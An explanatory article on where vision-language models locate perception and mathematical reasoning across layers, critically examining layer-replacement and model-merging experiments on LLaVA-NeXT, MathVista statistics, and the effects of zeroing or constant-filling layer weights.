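# Where perception and mathematical reasoning sit across the layers of vision-language models: evidence from layer knockouts

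## How a vision-language model is built and what a layer knockout measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Most openly available VLMs join a network that turns images into vectors (lists of numbers) to a large language model first trained on text alone. The language model is a stack of a few dozen layers with the same design but different weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers want to know whether some layers matter more for recognising what a picture shows and others for doing arithmetic. They usually test this with a layer knockout, in which they remove or replace one layer's contribution, ask the altered model the same questions, and count how many answers change from right to wrong.

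The best-known result comes from *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It concluded that image perception and world knowledge sit mostly in the early layers of the language model, and that mathematical reasoning sits in the middle-to-late layers. Later studies confirm parts of this claim and contradict others, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the models work and what the experiments measured.

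### From picture to answer

Suppose someone gives a VLM a photograph of a measuring cup and asks for the cup's total volume. The image encoder first cuts the photograph into small square patches and computes a vector of visual features for each. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with their captions. A projector then converts each feature vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, so that H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's features and H the converted vectors. Newer models use a small neural network instead.

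The converted vectors are the image tokens. They share the input sequence with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the language model in Qwen2.5-VL processes image tokens like the embedding of any other token. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, the encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide and the projector merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels therefore gives 1,024 patches and 256 image tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each image token is a list of 3,584 numbers.

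Every token, whether it came from the picture or the question, has a running vector that passes up through the layers. Each layer contains two modules. The attention module lets a token draw information from tokens earlier in the sequence, while the MLP module (a multilayer perceptron, a small network) transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, both modules work by addition:

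h ← h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Here h is the running vector. Knockouts are informative because each module adds its output to h. If a module contributes nothing, h still reaches the next layer with everything that earlier layers added to it, so a model with one disabled module can still produce an answer, often a correct one.

After the last layer, the model converts the running vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so when the picture comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens cannot depend on what the user asked. Attention has to carry information about the markings on the cup from the image tokens to the question or the answer, and several of the experiments were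 designed to identify the layer or layers where this happens.

In this literature, "where" means which layer of the language model. LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B, the successor of LLaVA that Chen and colleagues damaged, has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28. A smaller model can have more layers, as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL does with 36. Models can be compared by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. Layer 8 of 32 and layer 7 of 28 both have a relative depth of 0.25.

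The encoder has its own layers (32 in Qwen2.5-VL), which layer knockouts usually leave intact. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treated the encoder as a fixed feature extractor on the grounds that its developers had already optimised it heavily for vision. The encoder is also small. In LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B it has 303.5 million parameters and the projector has 20 million, compared with 8.03 billion for the language model (LLaVA model card, 2024). But the encoder still does much of the visual processing. An image token's features pass through the whole encoder before they reach the language model's first layer, and an encoder that can match photographs with captions must already represent much of what the photographs contain. "Perception in the early layers" can therefore refer only to what the language model does with features that the encoder has extracted.

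In some newer designs, image information enters the language model at more than one layer, so a result from LLaVA may not carry over to them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mechanism called DeepStack that takes features from several encoder layers and adds them at several layers of the language model. In the 8B version, DeepStack adds them at the language model's first three layers, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026).

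### The stages of training

Several kinds of knockout compare a VLM with an earlier version of itself, so the training between the two versions matters. Developers start with a text-only base model, which for LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B was Meta's LLaMA 3. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, more specific dataset. LLaVA-NeXT was fine-tuned in two stages. The first used 558,000 samples and changed only the projector, so that image tokens came to resemble input the language model could already process. The second used about 790,000 samples and changed the full model.

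*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that both stages of this common recipe have the same objective of making the correct text more probable. This objective does not reward accurate vision separately from good answers. The training data also mix the two. For the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues had a text-only model write 158,000 samples from captions and object coordinates, and they classed 77,000 of these samples as complex reasoning. Fine-tuning a language model into a VLM therefore also teaches it a style of answering and, probably, some reasoning.

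Qwen2.5-VL was trained for far longer. The Qwen team started with their text model Qwen2.5 and first trained only the encoder, on 1.5 trillion tokens. They then trained all the parameters on another 2 trillion, including plain text and mathematics with pictures, and on 0.6 trillion more with long videos and documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million examples, half of them without images, and direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result.

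Each training stage produces a complete set of weights, usually with the same number of layers and the same dimensions, so a researcher can replace layer 10 from after a stage with layer 10 from before it. The effect of the swap depends on what the model was trained on in that stage. Training LLaVA-NeXT from LLaMA 3 used about 1.35 million samples, most of them about images. Qwen2.5-VL differs from Qwen2.5 by about 4 trillion tokens of training on mixed material, so it would be rash to describe that difference as the ability to see.

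### The layer profile

Whatever the method of damage, the bookkeeping is the same. For each layer i the experimenter computes

v_i = accuracy with layer i knocked out − accuracy of the intact model

and the list of these numbers, from the first layer to the last, is the layer profile of the task. Liu, Wei and colleagues define it in this form under the name "task-layer interaction vector". A negative v_i means that the model does worse without the layer's normal contribution. A positive one means that it does better, which happens more often than one might expect.

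A hypothetical four-layer model illustrates how to read a profile. With all its layers intact, it names objects correctly in 60% of pictures and solves 40% of sums that appear in pictures.

| Layer knocked out | Objects: accuracy | Objects: v_i | Sums: accuracy | Sums: v_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | −30 | 25% | −15 |
| 2 | 48% | −12 | 38% | −2 |
| 3 | 59% | −1 | 24% | −16 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 | 43% | +3 |

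The profile for objects is (−30, −12, −1, 0) and the one for sums is (−15, −2, −16, +3). It is tempting to say that this model sees in layers 1 and 2 and calculates in layer 3. The second half of that has some support, because the loss of layer 3 ruins the sums and hardly touches the objects. But the sums also suffer when layer 1 goes, and the table cannot tell us whether layer 1 does arithmetic or whether the model can no longer read the digits. (Whether a layer that a task needs is also the place where the ability is stored is a further question.)

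The sizes of the drops can also be misleading. If the sums are multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing earns about 25%. Knocking out layer 1 or layer 3 then reduces the model to chance, so the difference between −15 and −16 is meaningless. The object task started at a higher accuracy and had further to fall, so its 30-point drop doesn't necessarily mean the knockout did twice as much damage.

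The formula does not account for answer length. A knockout applies to every token the model generates, so a worked solution of 200 tokens has many more chances for an error than a one-word answer, and one error can make the final result wrong. Tasks that need long answers may therefore look more fragile for reasons that have little to do with which layers do the mathematics.

### MathVista and its two halves

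To compare perception with mathematics, Chen and colleagues used *MathVista*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) assembled from 31 datasets. It has 6,141 questions, of which 1,000 form a smaller test set called testmini. Each question is labelled either General VQA (visual question answering), which makes up 44.6% of the benchmark, or Math VQA, which makes up 55.4%. Testmini seems to contain 460 general and 540 mathematical questions, because one of the modified models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 48.7% on the general questions, 28.9% on the mathematical ones and 38.0% overall, which matches 224 correct answers out of 460 and 156 out of 540.

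The measuring cup question is a real item from the general half of the dataset's Hugging Face copy, and its expected answer is 1000. A typical item from the math half comes from a college science collection and asks for the work done by a spring. Math VQA also contains geometry problems with diagrams, word problems with tables, function plots and intelligence-test puzzles. General VQA includes photographs of everyday scenes, but also bar charts, maps, scanned documents, school science diagrams and medical images.

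Chen and colleagues hypothesize that General VQA mainly tests perception and the recall of knowledge, and that Math VQA tests perception and reasoning. If so, both halves need perception, and the contrast between them is as much between knowledge and reasoning as between seeing and calculating. A fall on General VQA could then come from a loss of either perception or world knowledge, which explains why the headline claim names the two together.

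The contrast is weaker still because the questions in the general half were also chosen to require some mathematical reasoning. Lu and colleagues searched more than 70 existing datasets for such questions, using a filter to keep those with numeric answers or quantity words such as "most" or "average". Three annotators then judged the 4,949 that remained and were told to reject any that involved only counting, reading off a number or recalling a fact. The 2,739 questions they kept should therefore all need a little mathematics, although the measuring cup example suggests that the annotators were not always strict. So a layer used only for arithmetic could show up in both profiles.

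A model can also earn points on MathVista without seeing the picture. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the text of the questions, with two worked examples and step-by-step prompting, and it scored 29.2%. LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B, which does get the images, scores 37.5% according to its developers. Some of GPT-4's score surely comes from guessing, because 55.2% of the questions are multiple choice, and GPT-4 is a much stronger language model than LLaMA3-8B. Still, a VLM could lose much of its vision and keep a fair share of its score.

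Chen and colleagues measured the intact LLaVA-NeXT at 51.7% on General VQA and 25.4% on Math VQA, so drops in its mathematical profile cannot exceed 25.4 points, while drops in its general profile can reach 51.7. Small values of v_i may also be noise, since one percentage point on Math VQA is only five or six of the 540 questions. If a knockout changed the marks on 50 answers at random, with each change equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score would still typically move up or down by about seven questions, or 1.3 points.

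## Replacing one layer's weights with those of a related model

A donor replacement overwrites the weights of one layer with those of the same layer in a related model. The new layer still does something useful because it worked well in the donor, so the damage is usually milder than when a layer is disabled. The experimenter can choose a donor that differs from the original model mainly in the ability of interest. If a vision-language model starts to misread images after receiving a layer from a text-only model, the replaced layer is probably involved in perception.

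Chen and colleagues ran two such experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B, which they call LLaVA. In one, the donor was LLaMA, LLaVA's text-only base model. The other used a version of LLaVA that was better at mathematics, which they made by model merging, a way of combining the weights of existing models without further training.

### Merging LLaVA with a mathematics model

Merging begins with task vectors. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, written as one long list, then the task vector of a fine-tuned model is

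τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

In other words, it records how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved each weight. LLaVA has one task vector relative to LLaMA 3. Dart-Math, a LLaMA 3 model that its developers fine-tuned on mathematics problems, has another. Chen and colleagues added both to the base model in unequal parts:

θ_merged = θ_base + 0.9 · τ_VLM + 0.1 · τ_maths

They did this only for the language model and kept LLaVA's image encoder and projector as they were. Suppose that a certain weight is 0.50 in LLaMA, 0.60 in LLaVA and 0.40 in Dart-Math. The two task vectors then have the entries +0.10 and −0.10, and the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.58. A plain weighted average gives the same result, 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58. This is no accident. The two coefficients sum to 1, so the base model cancels out:

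θ_merged = 0.9 · θ_VLM + 0.1 · θ_maths = θ_VLM + 0.1 · (τ_maths − τ_VLM)

The last form shows that the merged model is LLaVA with a tenth of the weight changes from mathematical training added and a tenth of those from training on images removed.

It is not obvious that averaging two networks should produce a working network. The usual assumption is that models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close enough together for the points between them to be good models too. For LLaVA this seems to hold, as the MathVista scores of the merged models show:

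| Model merged into LLaVA | General VQA | Math VQA | All of MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 25.4 | 37.4 |
| Dart-Math (Prop2diff variant) | 48.7 | 28.9 | 38.0 |
| Dart-Math (Uniform variant) | 49.8 | 28.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 51.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA 3 fine-tuned on logic | 49.1 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| Magpie | 49.7 | 25.9 | 36.8 |
| MAmmoTH-2 | 51.1 | 25.7 | 37.4 |
| MAmmoTH-1 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 36.7 |

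All the donor models are versions of LLaMA 3 with extra training in mathematics or other reasoning. The Prop2diff variant of Dart-Math raised Math VQA by 3.5 points, the largest gain in the table, and lowered General VQA by 3.0 points, the largest loss. That is about 19 more correct answers on the mathematical half and 14 fewer on the general half, so the total hardly changed. Chen and colleagues describe the effect on General VQA as minimal, but that seems like an understatement because the loss is almost as large as the gain they set out to explain.

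The mathematical gain also appears on other benchmarks. With the same donor, the overall score on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, rose from 20.1% to 23.7%, and the score on the mathematical part of MMStar rose from 30.0% to 33.6%. MathVerse presents its problems in several versions that divide the information differently between text and picture. Merging with a language model apparently helps most when the problem is mostly text, since the gain was 4.8 points on the version with the most text and 1.4 points on the version that puts the whole question into the image.

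Chen and colleagues think LLaVA acquired mainly chain-of-thought reasoning from Dart-Math, meaning the practice of writing out intermediate steps before the answer. After the merge, answers to geometry and algebra questions grew to more than two and a half times their former length, while answers to questions about photographs and figures stayed about as long as before. Across question types, accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length. Results from the donor trained on logic also support this view. Chen and colleagues made that donor by fine-tuning LLaMA 3 on step-by-step solutions to logic problems. It raised the overall MathVerse score by 3.4 points, nearly as much as Dart-Math did, but raised the Math VQA score by only 1.3 points. Some of what the merge adds may therefore be a tendency to work through problems in steps rather than mathematical knowledge.

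### Putting LLaMA's layers back into LLaVA

For the experiment on perception, Chen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's MLP modules, one layer at a time, with the MLP module from the same layer of LLaMA, leaving the rest of LLaVA's weights unchanged. They then did the same with the attention modules. This gives four layer profiles, one for each type of module on each half of MathVista.

General VQA performance fell more when an early layer was replaced than when a late one was. Math VQA performance improved, and Chen and colleagues report that it did so consistently. They conclude that the perceptual abilities LLaVA gained from fine-tuning sit mainly in the early layers, and that LLaVA lost some of LLaMA's reasoning ability in gaining them.

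A LLaMA layer placed in LLaVA still does whatever it did in LLaMA, so the replacement removes only what fine-tuning on images changed. It can't locate an ability that both models share. For example, layer 20 might be vital for relating two objects to each other, but if it could already do this for objects described in text and fine-tuning didn't change it, its weights would be identical in the two models. Replacing it would then have no effect, and v_20 would be zero even though the model needs the layer.

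Chen and colleagues place world knowledge in the early layers together with perception, but replacing a LLaVA layer with LLaMA's provides only limited evidence for this. LLaVA surely got most of its world knowledge from LLaMA, which learned it from text, so a layer from LLaMA brings that knowledge with it. The replacement might break the link between a picture of the Eiffel Tower and what the model knows about Paris, but it can hardly show where the knowledge about Paris is. For that, Chen and colleagues have to rely on their other kind of knockout, in which they filled modules with a constant.

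Another possible explanation for the importance of the early layers is that replacing a layer does more harm near the input, whatever the layer's function. LLaVA's developers trained the projector together with the language model in the second stage of fine-tuning, so the image tokens suit LLaVA's first layers better than LLaMA's. An error in layer 2 also passes through 30 more layers, each of which receives input slightly unlike the input it received in training, whereas an error in layer 31 passes through only one.

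The improvement on Math VQA counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because if LLaMA's early layers just scrambled the signal, the mathematical questions should suffer as well. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' own account. They assume that Math VQA tests perception along with reasoning, so a model that has lost some of its perception should do worse on the mathematical questions too. Perhaps the recovered reasoning outweighs the lost perception, or perhaps LLaVA was getting most of its correct mathematical answers without relying much on the picture. The profiles alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

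*PlaM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial support from a similar experiment, which mixed the base language model's attention weights back into ranges of layers instead of overwriting single modules. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model with 32 layers, doing this in the late layers raised every score slightly. MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, rose from 36.4% to 37.0%. Doing it in the early layers lowered MMMU by 5.0 points and RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, by 3.8. This agrees with the finding that LLaVA's late layers can return to their text-only state with little loss in performance.

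The middle layers fit the pattern less well. Mixing base weights into them lowered RealWorldQA by 5.1 points, more than mixing into the early layers did, and the English version of MMBench by 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the early layers. On two Qwen models, mixing into the early or middle layers changed every percentage score by less than one point. So Wang and colleagues found a contrast between the late layers and all the others, and it is clear only in LLaVA. They also searched for the best settings for each model and task, which makes the small gains from late mixing look better than they are.

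### Putting LLaVA's layers back into the merged model

To locate mathematical reasoning, Chen and colleagues took the LLaVA model they had merged with Dart-Math and replaced a module in a single layer with the original LLaVA's version, which undoes the merge only there. If Math VQA performance falls, the merged weights in that module were contributing to the merge's gain. They report that replacing later layers hurt Math VQA more, and infer that the newly added reasoning resides in those layers.

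As before, the experiment compares two models. Both can do the mathematics that gives LLaVA its 25.4% on Math VQA, and no replacement takes this away, so the experiment can locate only the additional 3.5 points from the merge. Those points may have two sources, because the merge adds a tenth of τ_maths and subtracts a tenth of τ_VLM. Putting LLaMA's layers into LLaVA also removes training on images, and Math VQA improved when Chen and colleagues did that. The direct control would be to merge LLaVA with plain LLaMA in the same proportions, but their tables contain no such model. The merge with MAmmoTH-1 is a rough substitute. It subtracts the same tenth of τ_VLM and left Math VQA unchanged at 25.4%, which suggests that most of the gain from merging with Dart-Math comes from Dart-Math rather than from subtracting τ_VLM.

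Chen and colleagues make two very different claims about which layers matter for mathematical reasoning. In the main text, they write that "the later five or more layers" are crucial, but in the caption of the figure with the layer profiles, they write that a significant drop in Math VQA occurs "from 5 layer onwards". The model has 32 layers, so the last five are layers 28 to 32, which begin at a relative depth of 0.88. The range from layer 5 onwards contains 27 or 28 layers, depending on whether the numbering starts at zero or one, and begins at a relative depth of about 0.16. If the caption is right, the mathematical gain depends on nearly all of the model except the first few layers, including several layers that most people would call early.

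The caption is probably the better guide, since it describes the plotted values and refers to a region highlighted in blue. It also fits better with the lay summary for the conference, where Chen and colleagues write that merging spreads reasoning ability "across the entire network". If the gain depends on every layer from 5 upwards, that claim is close to the truth, and the summary's other claim, that reasoning skills reside in the later layers, needs qualifying. The abstract's "middle-to-late layers" falls somewhere between the two versions.

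It is also unclear whether the replacements were cumulative. For the experiment with LLaMA as donor, the main text describes masking out LLaVA's parameters "progressively" and "layer by layer", which could mean that each replacement stayed in place while the next was made. The caption gives accuracy changes after replacing "each" MLP or attention layer, which suggests that only one module was replaced at a time. The README of *VLM Merging*, the code repository that Chen and colleagues published, lists merging methods and scripts for merging and evaluation but mentions no script for the layer replacements.

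The conclusion could reverse depending on whether Chen and colleagues replaced one module at a time or accumulated replacements from the first layer upwards. If they replaced one at a time, a drop from layer 5 onwards means that undoing the merge in any one of those layers hurts Math VQA, while undoing it in one of the first few does not. If the replacements accumulated, the same drop means that the gain disappears once the first five layers are back to normal, which would make the early layers the important ones. It is more likely that they replaced one module at a time, because they introduce the method as a way to assess the influence of each module, and accumulated damage would have made General VQA performance increasingly worse towards the late layers, where they found the smallest effects.

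### The size of the effect

Whichever reading is correct, the experiment on the merged model divides a small number of questions among many modules. The merge produced about 19 extra correct answers out of 540. If five layers contributed equally, each would account for about four of these, and if 28 layers did, each would account for less than one. The contributions may not add up this way, because a step-by-step solution might need every merged layer, and undoing any one of them could then lose most of the gain. But the total gain is still only about 19 questions, and that number may itself be uncertain.

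A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions. Another 540 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.254 and n = 540, the standard error is √(0.1895 / 540) = 0.0187, or 1.9 percentage points. For the merged model's 28.9%, it is 2.0 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.9² + 2.0²), or about 2.7 points. A gain of 3.5 points would then be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and statistical significance usually requires about two.

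The models answered the same questions, though, which makes the comparison more precise. They mostly find the same questions hard, so the random choice of questions affects both scores similarly and largely cancels in the difference. Only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong contribute to that difference. Let b be the number that only the merged model got right and c the number that only the original got right. The gain is (b − c) / n, and if there were no real difference between the models, its standard error would be about √(b + c) / n.

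Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions the merged model gained (b) or lost (c), but b − c must be about 19, a gain of 3.5 points. If the model gained 39 questions and lost 20, the standard error is √59 / 540, or 1.4 points, and the gain is 2.5 standard errors from zero. If it gained 69 and lost 50, the standard error is 2.0 points and the gain is not significant. The gain is significant only if b + c is below roughly 90.

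In an appendix, Chen and colleagues mark the gain from the Prop2diff variant as significant at the 5% level. They do not name the test, but it was presumably paired, since an unpaired test would not have found the gain significant. They do not mark the Uniform variant's gain of 2.9 points, about 16 questions, as significant. The effect that the layer replacements are meant to locate is therefore close to the smallest detectable with 540 questions.

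The significance tests cover the gains from merging on Math VQA and several other benchmarks, but not on General VQA, and they don't cover any of the layer profiles. If replacing a module only undoes part of the merge, the drops in the merged model's profiles should be no larger than about 3.5 points. With 64 modules to replace and a 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if none had any effect.

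The long run of drops from layer 5 onwards could still be luck, because the values in a profile are not independent. Every v_i is a difference from the same starting score. If the merged model's 28.9% happens to be two points too high for this set of questions, replacements that make no real difference will tend to show a drop in every layer, because the altered models will not all repeat the same lucky answers. There is reason to expect some luck in the starting score, since Chen and colleagues chose the weight of 0.9 on MathVista itself, as the best of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. With only three candidates the bias is probably small, but so is the effect. Such a bias explains a general fall more easily than a difference between early and late layers, so the comparison between layers is more reliable than the size of the drops.

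The merge also made mathematical answers much longer, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gain largely to this. A layer could therefore matter in the experiment because it makes the model write out its steps, or because it helps the model get them right. Measuring answer length after each replacement would help separate these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues report lengths only for the complete merge.

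### Merging all but five layers, or only five

A different approach is to restrict the merge to some of the layers from the beginning and see how much of the gain survives. Chen and colleagues tried one such variant, which they call Swap5Layers, and compared it with the complete merge on two benchmarks:

| Model | MathVision | MathVerse, version with most text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 13.8 | 25.9 |
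| Complete merge with Dart-Math | 14.8 | 30.7 |
| Swap5Layers | 15.1 | 29.6 |

The variant kept about three quarters of the gain on MathVerse and matched the complete merge on MathVision, where the differences are tiny. Chen and colleagues included it in a comparison of merging methods to show that none was clearly better than simple averaging. They do not discuss what its results imply about where abilities are located.

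The result could be important, depending on what happened to the five layers. The variant is based on earlier work on layer swapping, which the paper describes as retaining specific layers while merging others. Elsewhere, the paper calls what is probably the same model Dart-keep-5layers. Both descriptions suggest that five layers kept LLaVA's weights and the other 27 were merged. If the five were the first five, the result would agree with the caption, because leaving the early layers out of the merge would lose little of the gain, but it would not show whether the last five layers are special. If instead only five layers were merged, and those five produced three quarters of the gain, that would be striking evidence that the gain comes from a small part of the model. The paper does not identify the layers or give a General VQA score for the variant. If the merge had left out the early layers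 and General VQA had stayed at 51.7%, that would have been good evidence for the claim about perception.

### Other models and the matching of layers

All of these layer profiles come from a single VLM. Chen and colleagues merged mathematics models into three others but did not repeat the layer analysis on them, and these merges were less successful. For Idefics2-8B, which descends from the Mistral language model, the five donors changed the Math VQA score by −1.3 to +1.9 points, with both variants of Dart-Math lowering it, and all five lowered the MathVision score. InternVL2-76B gained 0.8 points on Math VQA. Qwen2-VL-7B, merged with Qwen2-Math-7B, lost 0.6 points on Math VQA and 1.6 on General VQA, but gained 0.1 to 0.6 points on three other mathematics benchmarks.

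Chen and colleagues suggest that these VLMs had already seen a lot of mathematical text in training and so had less to learn from a mathematics model. That is plausible. Without a gain from the mathematics model, there is nothing for a replacement to undo, so this kind of knockout cannot be used to look for mathematical reasoning in the very models that are good at it. In the paper's conclusion, they limit the claim to VLMs trained only on pairs of images and text, but they leave this limitation out of the abstract and the lay summary.

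Merging can also damage newer models. In *FRISM*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) added the task vector of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a text model trained for long reasoning, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At a strength of 0.1, the MathVista score fell from 68.1% to 65.4%. At 0.15, it fell to 32.9%, and accuracy on TextVQA, which mostly requires reading text in photographs, fell from 85.5% to 69.1%. Another reasoning model, OpenThinker3-7B, did much less harm at the same strengths. Evidently, two models can share an ancestor and still be too different to combine without damage. Donor replacement swaps a whole module, though only in one layer, and if the donor is too different, a drop in score may reflect a poor fit more than a missing ability.

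*Beyond Layer-Wise Merging* (CVPR 2026) argues that corresponding layers of a VLM and a language model can differ substantially in function, so merging layer 10 of one with layer 10 of the other may combine incompatible weights. In its alternative, Chain-of-Merging, the VLM first describes the picture in a caption, and the text model receives the caption and the question. The method then compares the running vectors of the two models for every pair of layers and merges each VLM layer with its closest match, or leaves it unchanged if no match is close enough. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this improved results on mathematical benchmarks by 4.4% on average and also improved general visual understanding.

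If same-numbered layers in two models do different jobs, replacing one with the other may remove one function and insert a second copy of another, rather than compare two versions of one component. How serious this is depends on the models' history. It hardly matters in the experiment on the merged model, because each layer differs from its replacement by a tenth of the distance between LLaVA and Dart-Math. LLaMA and LLaVA are further apart, but LLaVA's layers began as copies of LLaMA's and changed only in the second stage of fine-tuning, over about 790,000 samples, so most of them probably still do much the same work. It is much less safe to assume this for Qwen2.5-VL, which is separated from its text-only ancestor by some 4 trillion tokens of training. The success of Chain-of-Merging does not prove that layers have changed places, because the method also adjusts the merging weights for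 each layer and each question, which could help even if every layer's best partner had the same number. Its matching score also penalizes pairs that are far apart in depth.

Huang and colleagues question whether the layer is the right unit of analysis. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple components ordered by size, to split the reasoning model's task vector within each weight matrix. When they added groups of these components to Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately, different groups worked best at different strengths. They then trained a small set of coefficients that set how much of each component to add, while keeping the model's answers to ordinary visual questions close to the original. The average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 49.4%, compared with 47.9% when they used a single coefficient for each whole matrix. The same matrix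 can apparently contain both changes that help reasoning and changes that interfere with vision. A donor replacement swaps in all of these changes at once, so v_i measures their net effect.

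## Disabling a layer with zeros or constant weights

Donor replacement can only show where two models differ. To measure everything a layer contributes, including what LLaVA inherited from LLaMA, researchers can disable one of the layer's modules by overwriting its weights with values that retain little or nothing of what it learned. These values can be zeros, a small constant, the average of the old weights, or random noise. Chen and colleagues used a constant, while Liu and colleagues, who introduced the task-layer interaction vector, mostly used zeros.

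### What a disabled module adds to the running vector

The simplest way to disable a module is to set all its weights to zero. The module multiplies its inputs by its weights, so its output becomes zero and the running vector h passes through unchanged. This is exact if the module has no bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input. Llama-3.1-8B, as configured in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), has none.

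Uniform filling sets every weight of a matrix to 1/N, where N is the size of the matrix's first dimension. A matrix computes each output coordinate as a weighted sum of its inputs. With equal weights, every output coordinate becomes the same number:

y_j = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / N

The value of N depends on how the software stores a matrix. PyTorch, which most of these models run on, puts the outputs first, so N is the number of outputs. *VLM Merging* lists no knockout script, so this reading relies on the paper's wording and PyTorch's convention.

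An illustrative calculation shows how much a filled module adds. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the running vector has 4,096 coordinates, and the MLP expands it to 14,336 before shrinking it again (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)). The model rescales the running vector before each module so that its coordinates have a typical size of about 1. If 4,096 numbers of that size have random signs, their sum is typically about √4,096 = 64 in either direction. Suppose it is 64. (LLaMA also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which this example ignores.)

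The MLP has three matrices. The first two each turn the 4,096 inputs into 14,336 outputs, and after filling, every one of these outputs is 64 / 14,336 = 0.0045. The module puts one set of outputs through a function called SiLU, which roughly halves numbers this small, and multiplies the two sets together, giving 0.0022 × 0.0045 = 0.00001. The third matrix sums the 14,336 products and divides by 4,096:

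14,336 × 0.00001 / 4,096 ≈ 0.00004

The attention module has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws from the others. With constant weights, their scores are all within about 0.01 of zero, so each token takes an almost equal average of the value vectors for itself and all earlier tokens. These vectors have 1,024 coordinates, each equal to 64 / 1,024 = 0.0625. The last matrix averages 4,096 of these numbers, so the module adds about 0.06 to each coordinate of h. It would add less if the inputs summed to a positive number for some tokens and a negative number for others.

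Filling an MLP with uniform weights is therefore nearly the same as zeroing it. This would still hold if N were the number of inputs, in which case the MLP would add 0.00012 and attention 0.016. The MLP seems to add almost nothing, although Chen and colleagues write that the substitution "introduces significant noise".

The constant may matter for attention. Adding 0.0625 to each of 4,096 coordinates means adding a vector of length 4. How much this disturbs a token depends on the length of its running vector, and *LatentLens* (2026) found that image tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. In models built on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B, some image tokens had lengths above 100,000. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also showed that the running vector grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. The same constant should therefore disturb text tokens more than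 image tokens, and have a larger effect in early layers than in late ones, regardless of what those layers do.

Mean replacement sets each weight to the average of the original weights. Trained weights are usually positive about as often as negative, so their average should be close to zero, and mean replacement should have nearly the same effect as zeroing.

Replacing a module's weights with random noise is far more destructive, because the module then adds a large vector in an arbitrary direction. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the model produced incoherent text with little connection to the question. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how far attention moves the running vectors into directions they did not already occupy. Their index was 0.06 for trained attention and 0.44 when they replaced its query, key and value matrices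 with random numbers.

Noise does much less harm if it affects only the attention scores, which set how much information each token takes from the others. Xi and colleagues replaced these scores with random values in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9% on MathVista and rose from 65.75% to 66.54% on RealWorldQA. The model seems able to work with random attention scores as long as the matrices that transform the information are intact.

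### Why zero is not a neutral value

Even zeroing, which adds nothing, can do damage that has little to do with the task. Suppose a module always adds about 5 to a certain coordinate, plus or minus 0.1 depending on the picture. The later layers were trained on inputs that contain this 5. Zeroing removes the constant as well as the variation, so accuracy may fall sharply even if the information about the picture was unimportant.

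Researchers who study text models often deal with this by replacing the module's output instead of its weights. In mean ablation, they substitute the average output over many inputs, which preserves the constant 5 and removes only the variation. This is different from averaging the weights. In resample ablation, they substitute the output from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes searching for the constant that harms the model least. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation because zeroing can push a model far from its usual internal states. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value, although its main experiments use it.

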